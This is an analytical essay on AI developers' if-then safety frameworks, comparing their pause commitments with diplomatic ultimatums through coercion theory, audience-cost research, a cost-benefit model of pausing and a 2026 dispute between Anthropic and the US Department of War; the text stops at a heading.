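# Bluff-calling and the credibility of AI labs' if-then safety commitments

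## What an ultimatum is, and what a lab's if-then commitment says

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models, such as help with building a biological weapon. The American company Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others followed. Most of these documents centre on a conditional promise, which policy researchers call an if-then commitment. The company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, stated safeguards will be in place, and that it will pause if they are not ready. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework, but companies first made these promises voluntarily, and the value of a voluntary promise depends largely on how strongly other people expect the company to keep it.

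Diplomats know this problem from ultimatums. A government that threatens war unless its demands are met by a deadline, then does nothing when they aren't, will have trouble getting others to believe its next threat.

### The ultimatum

In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, and William Simons examine seven cases in which the United States tried to coerce another government mainly by threat. They say an ultimatum has three parts: a specific demand, a time limit for complying, and a threat of punishment for not complying. The threat has to be severe enough to make compliance the better choice, and credible, meaning that the opponent expects the issuer to carry it out.

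The crisis over Kuwait shows all three. Iraq invaded in August 1990. In late November the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw by 15 January 1991 and threatened war if it did not. The bombing began on 16 January.

Governments often imply the demand, the time limit or the threat instead of stating it. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008), a review of George's work, classes this as a tacit ultimatum. When a government makes a demand with no explicit threat or time limit, George called it a try-and-see approach. When it threatens to increase the pressure step by step, he called it gradually turning the screw.

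Unlike an ultimatum, a deterrent threat is meant to keep someone from starting something, so it needs no deadline. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. If a guard says he will shoot anyone who crosses a line, the person who might cross determines when he shoots, and the guard is happy to wait forever. But a threat meant to make someone move can't wait indefinitely. "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes," Schelling writes. The deadline is easy to get wrong, since too little time makes compliance impossible and too much makes it unnecessary.

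Schelling adds that a threat offers a choice only if the other side also believes the implied assurance ("stop, and I won't shoot"), a condition that people who make threats tend to forget. Someone who expects punishment either way has no reason to comply.

### How ultimata go wrong

George and Simons draw four dangers from the historical record. The fifth item below comes from the deadline itself.

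1. The opponent takes the ultimatum for a bluff and rejects it. The issuer must then carry out a punishment it may never have wanted, or drop it in full view; to force that choice is to call the bluff. George and Simons think it possible that President Johnson issued no ultimatum to North Vietnam in early 1965 for fear of exactly this.
2. The opponent believes the threat and strikes first. In July 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil while demanding that Japan leave China, a tacit ultimatum in George and Simons's reading, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.
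3. The opponent stiffens, because giving in would be humiliating or too costly at home. This was probably part of why Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait.
4. The opponent professes to accept but attaches reservations that empty part of the demand. American officials dreaded such a conditional acceptance from Iraq. Jon Alterman, in a chapter of Art and Cronin's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), writes that partial compliance was the Bush administration's "nightmare scenario", because it would have sapped the coalition's will to fight.
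5. The deadline passes and the issuer keeps negotiating. The opponent learns that the date meant little, and the issuer's position weakens further.

Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) collected 87 ultimata issued between 1920 and 2020 and found that the target complied in almost half of them, according to HCSS's announcement of *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* (2023). Sweijs treats the bluff as one of four types of ultimatum, alongside the dictate, the conditional declaration of war and the brinkmanship ultimatum. The success rate was similar in George and Simons's much smaller sample, where the United States used an explicit or tacit ultimatum in four of seven cases. It worked in Laos in 1961–62 and over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it failed with Japan and Iraq. In both successes President Kennedy paired the threat with real concessions,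 so the outcome was not due to the threat alone.

Levy points out that George studied only cases in which a government had decided to try coercion. A leader who expects the other side to call the bluff can keep quiet, as Johnson may have done, and the case never enters the data. The success rate in such counts is therefore a poor guide to how often an empty ultimatum would work.

Schelling argues that a called bluff hurts the issuer mainly by discrediting other commitments it still wants people to believe. "If commitments could be undone by declaration they would be worthless," he writes. Careful wording offers little protection. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall, the United States could argue that it had never strictly promised to prevent such a thing. Schelling judged that its inaction still did it some harm, because people had expected it to act.

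### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky gave the standard statement of the lab's promise in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay building or releasing the model, if needed, until the mitigations are ready. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

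A lab's if-then commitment also has three parts. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the promise. The required safeguards are the protections the developer owes once a model crosses that threshold. The pause is what follows if the safeguards are missing. It can mean a halt to deployment, which keeps the model from users, or a halt to development, which stops further training of the model and is a far greater sacrifice for the lab.

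Karnofsky works through one example in detail, and most frameworks contain a version of it. The worry is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Very few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it to kill, but a capable enough model would make it available to anyone with access.

In the example, an AI model crosses the threshold if it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests defining this as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

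The developer must then have two safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice, and it must store the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. Both safeguards are needed because users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training companies give models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can remove that training altogether.

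A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky expects this to mean that developers will pause development once there are warning signs that the threshold is near, to avoid finishing a model and then discovering that it is too dangerous to store.

To find out whether a model could help novices make a weapon, a developer would ideally give them a laboratory and the model, ask them to make one, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so labs mostly rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail the real task. A careful lab also leaves a buffer by requiring safeguards once the tests show that the model is close to the threshold.

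The timing of an if-then commitment resembles Schelling's line more than his deadline, because the commitment sets no date and falls due whenever a model reaches the specified capability.

The early frameworks all followed this pattern, but their promises differed in strength. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version described in Karnofsky's Carnegie primer, graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-3, for example, required security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic committed to pausing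 deployment and development as needed to keep to its levels.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", and it would decide case by case which safeguards a given threshold required. A reader could tell if OpenAI or Anthropic broke its rule, but this wording would have made a violation by Google DeepMind much harder to identify.

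### Who publishes safety frameworks

If-then commitments appealed to labs and others partly because people who disagreed about AI could all agree to them. Someone who thinks dangerous models are a year away expects such a commitment to require strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks those models are a fantasy expects it to require only a few rounds of testing.

The idea spread quickly after METR introduced it in 2023. By the time Karnofsky wrote, a year after Anthropic's first RSP, three leading companies had relatively detailed frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, explaining how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and not developing or deploying a model if no mitigation could keep it below them. They also said they would have frameworks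 ready by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi. The Seoul promise set a deadline but no penalty for missing it, and another METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had no framework, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

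A company can publish a framework without making an if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, so that count is out of date.

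The texts change often, so a reader should check the version number first. METR's *Published company policies* shows four versions of Anthropic's RSP from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more, from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4.

Longer frameworks have not always contained firmer commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the twelve companies' documents, describes commitments so vague that an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every best practice its peers already use would score 54 percent, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks but judged that they "have weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits, or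 a clear statement of who decides. As with an ultimatum, nobody can call a bluff on such a commitment without being able to tell that the condition for acting on it has been met.

Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to hold on their own. He saw them as prototypes for regulation and doubted that they would stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Suppose a model crosses its threshold and the lab releases it before the required safeguards are ready. If a government failed to follow through on an ultimatum in this way, others would take its next threat less seriously. Does a lab's safety framework lose credibility in the same way? Must outsiders see the lab enforce it before they have reason to believe it?

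## Checking whom the commitment addresses and whether it makes a demand

An ultimatum lets its target avoid the threatened action by complying, as Iraq could have avoided the bombing in January 1991 by leaving Kuwait. In a standard if-then commitment, a lab says it will pause if its own model becomes dangerous, and no rival, government or customer can prevent the pause by giving in. That makes the commitment closer to a promise than to a threat, and it changes who is harmed when the lab backs down.

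*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, distinguishes threats, promises and warnings by whether the speaker commits himself to an action and whether he directs someone else to act or refrain. A conditional threat does both, a promise only commits the speaker, and a warning does neither and only reports that harm is coming. In the article's example, a dancer tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time with the music. This is a warning if he means he will do it by accident and a threat if he means he will do it on purpose. To classify a safety framework, a reader can check whether it contains a directive and, if so, who is supposed to obey it.

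### Four possible addressees

The table applies the parts of an ultimatum to a standard if-then commitment.

| Addressee | Demand | Time limit | Penalty for refusing | Who pays if the lab pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | None | None | None | The lab, while rivals gain ground |
| Governments | None | None | None | The lab, and any agency that wanted the model |
| The lab's own staff | Have the required safeguards ready | The moment a model crosses the threshold | The model does not ship, or training stops | The whole company, including the leaders who set the rule |
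| Customers and the public | None | None | None | The lab, and customers who have to wait |

Only the staff receive anything like an ultimatum. The company's leaders tell its engineers and security teams that the model will not be released unless the safeguards exist by the time it needs them. This is a real demand, with a deadline that depends on the model's progress. But the leaders would be imposing the penalty on their own company, and they can also rewrite the policy.

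An if-then commitment requires nothing of rival labs, and they might benefit if the lab that made it paused. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its RSP, thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another lab's pause as an opportunity. A competitor clause mentions rivals but changes only the lab's own obligations.

Governments are a harder case, because some supporters of these frameworks hoped that a pause would alarm officials into regulating. But a standard if-then commitment makes no demand of officials, since it specifies no law to pass, no deadline and no consequence for missing it. Karnofsky also doubts that the alarm would work. He expects that a lab pausing alone in the present political climate would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

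The lab makes its promise to customers and the public, and here the comparison with a called bluff fails most clearly. A government that drops a threat relieves its target, which escapes the punishment, but a lab that drops its pause leaves the public with the risk that the safeguards were supposed to reduce.

### When a threat costs its maker, and when a promise does

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a statement that, if the other party behaves a certain way, the speaker will do something he would plainly prefer not to do. A householder who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat, but one who says he will call the police is only giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway.

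A lab's pause has the first feature, because pausing loses the lab revenue and lets competitors catch up. It lacks the second, because the lab's own conduct determines whether it has to pause. The lab trains the model, runs the tests that show whether the model has crossed the threshold, and builds the safeguards.

Threats and promises also differ in when the person making them has to follow through. A promise must be kept if it succeeds in changing the other party's behavior, while a threat must be carried out only if it fails to.

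Schelling's arithmetic for threats is short. Suppose that a successful threat is worth 1 to its maker, that it fails with probability P, and that carrying it out would then cost Y. On average, making the threat is worth

(1 − P) − P × Y

against zero for staying silent. With a 10 percent chance of failure, the threat pays as long as carrying it out would cost less than nine times what success would bring. With a 50 percent chance, it pays only if the cost is smaller than the prize. A government that is confident of compliance can therefore threaten a war it badly wants to avoid.

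A lab can't make the same bet, because nobody else's compliance lowers P. The lab must pause whenever a model is ready before its safeguards are. It can make that less likely by starting on the safeguards early, as the commitment is meant to encourage. It can also make a pause less likely in worse ways, by setting the threshold higher or interpreting its test results generously.

Excessive size also matters differently for threats and promises. Schelling notes that if a man threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour when a milder threat would have been enough, the neighbour probably still complies and the man loses nothing by exaggerating. But someone who promises more than he needed to has to deliver all of the excess.

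This helps explain the pressure on Anthropic's higher safety levels. Karnofsky understood them to require protecting a model's weights against state-backed attackers, possibly within about two years. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by about as much. A government can maintain an excessive threat for as long as it works, but a lab that has promised too much has a reason to scale back its promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

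### A forcing function, or a rope around the mast

People also make commitments against themselves. Schelling borrows the example of a dieter who doesn't trust his willpower and announces the diet, or bets that he will keep to it, so that he won't be free to change his mind later. The stake has to be larger than what he gains by eating, or he will break the diet anyway and lose the bet too.

Some people read Anthropic's RSP as this kind of device. They thought the company had bound itself in advance, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. They expected AI companies to do the wrong thing under commercial pressure and wanted to leave them as little later discretion as possible. They feared that a vague policy would let a company rationalize whatever it already wanted to do. The text supported their reading, since Anthropic had committed to pausing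 deployment and development as needed.

Karnofsky rejects this reading. Speaking only for himself, he gives three goals that he had in mind when he worked on the idea with METR in 2023:

1. The policy should be a forcing function, meaning a rule that makes a company work urgently on safeguards because it has said in public that it needs them.
2. Companies should try out practices that governments could later turn into regulation.
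3. Testing for dangerous abilities, and tying the tests to specific dangers, should build wider agreement about the risks and what to do about them.

Karnofsky says none of these goals needed ironclad commitments. For the first, it was enough that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set for itself. A long voluntary pause was never a core goal, and he thinks it is a mistake to get responsible labs to slow down while others don't.

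Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. Its researchers prioritised classifiers, separate systems that screen conversations for help with weapons, largely because the RSP required models to withstand such attacks. Other teams also had to run the classifiers in the live product, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get outside companies that offer Claude to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very like the RSP. He is less sure about security, where the focus on stopping theft of the weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary protections.

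Karnofsky was defending a revision he had pushed for over about a year, so he is hardly neutral. Still, his account fits the doubts about voluntary promises he published in 2024. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he concedes that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training. That concession brings the two readings closer than he suggests, because a forcing function needs a consequence for failure, and the pause was the strongest one available.

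The readings differ on how much it matters when a lab breaks a commitment. On the mast reading, a commitment the lab can drop whenever it wants is useless, like a rope that comes loose whenever Odysseus asks, so a single breach removes most of its value. On the forcing-function reading, a lab can miss its target, or lower it, and still have better safeguards than it would have built otherwise. People who disagree about how serious a broken commitment is often disagree about which of these they thought they had been promised. The main example is the dispute over Anthropic's February revision.

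### Which of Sweijs's four types a framework resembles

According to HCSS, all 87 ultimata in Sweijs's study carried a threat of violent punishment. No safety framework contains such a threat, but his four types of ultimatum still help show what the frameworks lack.

Only a party strong enough to impose its terms can issue a dictate, and a lab that pauses imposes nothing on anyone else. A conditional declaration of war makes war the consequence of refusing a demand. President George W. Bush's demand in March 2003 that Saddam Hussein and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours reads like one. A lab's framework includes nothing comparable to the order or the war.

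In a brinkmanship ultimatum, the issuer goes to the edge of catastrophe to make the other side yield. In an October 2017 interview, which HCSS republished, Sweijs put Madrid's ultimatums to the Catalan government during Spain's crisis over Catalan independence in this class. His reason was that the central government was clearly the stronger party and was using threats to get cooperation without large-scale force. A lab racing its rivals may well be near a catastrophe of some kind, but its framework doesn't use that danger to extract anything from them.

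The remaining category, the bluff, is the closest of the four if a lab has no intention of pausing. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* observes that bluffs work best in deterrence, where the issuer doesn't have to show that it is willing to act. A lab that makes a pause commitment doesn't have to show this either until a model crosses the threshold, so outsiders can't tell before then whether it means it. But an empty pause commitment would ordinarily be called an insincere promise, because the lab wants people to think it is careful, whereas a government that bluffs wants its target to do something.

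Sweijs's success rates don't transfer to frameworks either. Targets complied in almost half the cases. In the interview, which drew on an earlier version of the data with 86 cases, Sweijs said that half of the targets refused at first, but that the issuers then turned to coercive measures or force and eventually got their way nine times out of ten. HCSS's announcement of the finished book says only that they did so in most of the cases that escalated. On either account, much of the success came after the threat had failed, because the issuer had the power to force the result. A lab that has paused has no further way to make anyone comply.

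### The Department of War's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 a lab was itself the target of a demand. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were part of Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from its RSP. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department was using the model.

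The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

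Hegseth named two possible penalties. The department could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or the department could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts, and make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

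This had all three parts of George and Simons's definition. It was also a threat in Schelling's sense, because carrying it out would hurt the department, which then had no AI model other than Claude in its classified systems. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes a defence official saying of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now". But the first penalty treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. The California court later held this contradiction against the government.

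Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. That same month it dropped the pause commitment from its RSP, so a lab's firmness about one commitment is a poor guide to its firmness about another.

The department carried out its threat. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and called the decision final.

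It was not quite final. On 4 March, the day the formal letter reached Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract draft, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The department carried out its penalty, then weakened the effect by continuing to negotiate after its own deadline.

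The department made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in an appeal brief. The California court suspended the first in March. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

The second designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend it. In that order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, with one of the three judges dissenting. According to Krumins and Ligon's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026),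 the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

The ultimatum failed to coerce Anthropic, which went to court instead of giving in, and the department had to start replacing a model that its own officials said they needed. Carrying out the threat may still have helped the department with other companies. The California judge concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's request for a rehearing argues that the September ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The next contractor to receive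 such a demand has good reason to take it seriously.

A lab that carried out a pause would gain nothing of this kind, because its framework has no future target to intimidate. But it could gain the confidence of people who depend on its promises.

### What would turn a framework into an ultimatum

A lab could write a real ultimatum if it wanted to. The document would need:

1. an addressee outside the lab;
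2. a specific demand that the addressee is able to meet;
3. a date, or an event that both sides can observe, by which the addressee must meet it;
4. a penalty that would hurt the addressee more than complying would, and that the addressee expects the lab to impose even at a cost to itself;
5. an assurance that the addressee will escape the penalty if it complies.

The standard if-then commitment has a version of the third, since it falls due when a model reaches a stated capability, although the lab usually decides when that has happened. It lacks the other four. If a lab told a government to require independent audits of advanced models by 1 July or lose access to the lab's models, the threat would have all five, provided officials believed it. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude suggests that losing access could hurt. Its treatment of Anthropic, which had only declined a demand, suggests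 how a government might respond if a lab made one.

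## Estimating whether a lab would carry out a pause

A lab that promises to pause gives up almost nothing until a model crosses a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready. The lab must then either stop or go ahead. An outsider can try to predict its choice by starting from that decision and reasoning backwards, which game theorists call backward induction.

### The choice on the day

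Suppose the lab has a finished model, its tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, and its framework requires it to hold back deployment until the safeguards exist. A lab that looks only to its own interests will pause if

C < p × (A + L) + H

- **C** is the cost of pausing: the revenue the lab forgoes and the customers, staff and technical lead it loses to rivals.
- **p** is the chance that outsiders can tell that the model crossed the line and that the lab went ahead anyway.
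- **A** is the audience cost, meaning what the lab loses with its staff, customers, partners and the public when they see it break its word.
- **L** is any legal penalty.
- **H** is the harm from going ahead that the lab itself would bear, averaged over the chance that it happens. If the model helped someone carry out an attack, for instance, the lab would face lawsuits and lose business.

A lab can be punished for a breach only if someone notices it, so p multiplies A and L. It doesn't multiply H, because a disaster would hurt the lab whether or not anyone had noticed the breach beforehand.

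The following numbers are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic easy. The safeguards need another six months and each month of delay costs the lab $500 million, so C is $3 billion. Outsiders have a 50 percent chance of finding out, and if they do, the lab loses $3 billion in audience costs. L is zero, since current statutory fines are too small to matter at this scale. Going ahead carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the lab $50 billion, so H is $0.5 billion. The expected cost of going ahead is

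0.5 × ($3 billion + $0) + $0.5 billion = $2 billion

The lab saves $1 billion by going ahead, so the pause is not credible. Each row below changes only one number.

| Change | Cost of pausing | Expected cost of going ahead | Does the lab pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | No |
| The pause lasts three months, not six | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion | Yes |
| The chance that outsiders find out rises to 90 percent | $3.0 billion | $3.2 billion | Yes |
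| The audience cost doubles to $6 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | Yes |
| A larger lead over rivals cuts the cost of delay to $300 million a month | $1.8 billion | $2.0 billion | Yes |

Audits and other ways of improving detection won't make a lab pause if the audience cost is too low. If that cost were $2 billion, going ahead would cost the lab $2.5 billion even if outsiders were certain to find out, and it would still not pause.

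An outsider won't know these numbers but can make a rough estimate from a range. With the other numbers as in the first row, the lab pauses if the safeguards take less than four months. Someone who thinks they could take anywhere from two to eight months, with every length equally likely, should put the chance of a pause at one in three.

The calculation also shows why anyone would want the promise. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage in total, a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion. The lab bears only a twentieth of that loss, though the full amount is more than three times the cost of the pause.

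The people who run a lab may care about more than its finances. If they gave the harm to everyone else a quarter of the weight they give the lab's own losses, H would rise to about $2.9 billion and they would pause. A weight of a little over a tenth would be enough. For a company whose founders say they started it to make AI safe, this weight may be the number that matters most, and it is the hardest one for outsiders to observe. It can also shrink under pressure, for instance if the leaders persuade themselves that a rival would release something just as dangerous anyway.

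### Why an early promise is cheap

Suppose that three years earlier, when the lab publishes its framework, it sees a one in five chance of ever having a finished model without the safeguards to match. If that happens, it will go ahead, and having made the promise will cost it an extra $1.5 billion on average (half of the $3 billion audience cost). The promise therefore has an expected cost of $300 million, which the lab wouldn't face for three years. In return, the lab immediately gets goodwill, an easier time recruiting people who worry about safety, and perhaps some relief from regulation.

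If those benefits are worth more than $300 million, a lab gains by making the promise even if it expects to break it. A lab that fully intends to pause would publish the same document, so an outsider can't tell from the text alone which kind of lab wrote it.

Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment believable. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they will suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a threat on television. They can also sink costs by taking them on up front, for example by mobilizing troops. Slantchev, another political scientist, distinguishes the two by when the costs fall. Leaders bear sunk costs whatever happens, but bear the costs of tying their hands only if they don't follow through.

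In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, because a leader who would back down if challenged has no reason to make a commitment and then be penalized for breaking it. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, and a lab can do so more easily than most, because the challenge may be years away or never come, and outsiders may not notice when it does. A lab that publishes a pause commitment is attempting to tie its hands, but the commitment binds the lab only weakly if p is low.

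A lab sinks costs when it builds safeguards before it needs them. In Fearon's pure case, spending money up front shows how much a leader cares but doesn't change the leader's later choice. Slantchev objects that mobilizing an army does both, because it costs money and also changes the later choice by making fighting cheaper.

Early work on safeguards is like mobilization in this respect. If it cuts the pause in the example from six months to three, the promise becomes credible without any change in what outsiders can see or how much they care. Readers of a framework should therefore give more weight to what the lab has already built and paid for than to how firmly the framework is worded.

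CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in October 2023. It classed public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, and licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs.

Spending doesn't always persuade, though. In a 2016 experiment by Kai Quek, people with more resolve paid more to signal it, but observers didn't find their threats any more credible. Outsiders also rarely see a lab's security budget.

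Tying one's hands may also be rare in practice. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have avoided binding themselves during the Cold War and since, because a leader without an exit can be dragged into the wrong war. On this view, it is unsurprising that safety frameworks contain escape clauses and that labs keep the right to amend them, since labs have the same reason as governments to fear being stuck with a mistaken commitment.

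### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The standard reference is a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who use the example of a flood plain. A government that doesn't want people to build there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But if people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build.

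Nuclear threats have the same structure. Reiter describes the American policy of massive retaliation, announced in 1954, under which even minor aggression against an ally could bring a general nuclear war. The threat was worth making if it kept the peace. But if the Soviet Union had attacked an ally anyway, carrying out the threat would have invited the destruction of the United States. Schelling concluded that a credible threat should leave as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to carry it out.

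A lab's plan to pause can also be time-inconsistent. When the lab publishes its promise, the promise attracts recruits and goodwill only if people believe it, so the best plan includes a real pause. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the lab already has the recruits and most of the goodwill, and pausing would cost it $3 billion. The lab may then prefer not to pause, even if its leaders were sincere at the start and have learned nothing new since.

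The leaders may still keep to the plan if the lab will need people to believe its later promises. Breaking its word now would make the lab less credible, and that loss is part of A. This incentive is weaker if the leaders think the next model or two will decide the whole race, because they then expect to have little use for a good reputation afterwards.

Dropping the promise could be the right decision if a lab has learned, for example, that it set the threshold too low or that a safeguard does less than it hoped. But a lab that just doesn't want to accept the losses from a pause can give the same explanation.

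### What backing down costs governments

Nobody has run experiments on how people respond when an AI lab backs out of a promised pause, but there is a large body of research on presidents who back down from threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) started it.

Tomz put short stories into surveys of the American public. In each story, a foreign country invades its neighbour and the United States sends no troops. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. Others read that he had threatened force and then done nothing. Since the outcome is the same, any difference in approval of the president must come from the empty threat.

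The empty threat raised disapproval of the president by 16 percentage points. The increase was larger when he had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people. When asked why they disapproved, 72 percent cited his saying one thing and doing another.

A lab, however, promises to hold back, and *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, tested a promise closer to that. In the summer of 2014 they gave 2,226 Americans a similar story and added a version in which the president says the country will stay out and then sends troops. They also told some respondents that the president changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed. The table gives the share who approved.

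| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no explanation | Approval, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Dropping the threat led to a 22-point loss, and breaking the promise to hold back led to a 12-point loss. Levy and colleagues suggest that the penalty for breaking the promise was smaller partly because the promise had no stated conditions, so respondents may have understood it as "we will stay out for now". A framework with a clear threshold gives a lab less of this ambiguity to rely on.

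The last column is the more worrying one for anyone relying on audience costs. When the president gave an explanation, breaking the promise to hold back brought no penalty that the survey could detect, and dropping the threat raised the president's approval. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found much the same in 2012. In their experiment, 33 percent approved of a president who never got involved, against 39 percent for one who made a threat and then backed down, citing new information. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude from their study that the excuse removed the penalty than that it raised approval.

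A lab can nearly always find new information to cite. In the example, a good explanation that halved A would reduce the expected cost of going ahead from $2 billion to $1.25 billion. If the explanation removed A altogether, only the $0.5 billion of direct harm would remain.

How much an explanation reduces the punishment for a broken promise depends on what people are punishing. Tomz's preliminary evidence suggested that they care about the country's reputation, and Levy and colleagues found that worry about whether others would believe future American promises played a large part. But *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a Duck of Minerva blog post on research with Nicholas Sambanis, reports that people care more about whether the leader seems competent. If that is right, a lab that breaks a promise with good reasons and a replacement policy ready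 has less to fear than one that seems to have lost control of its plans.

Audience costs also help credibility only if the other side expects them. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) gave 1,404 Americans a scenario in which a foreign leader threatens to remove a US military base by force and then does nothing. Respondents thought the leader's approval at home would be 28.6 points lower than if he had made no threat. While the outcome was still open, the threat also made them 22 to 24 points more likely to expect an attack. Ordinary people therefore seem to understand the mechanism, but decision makers may not use it.

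### The historians' doubts

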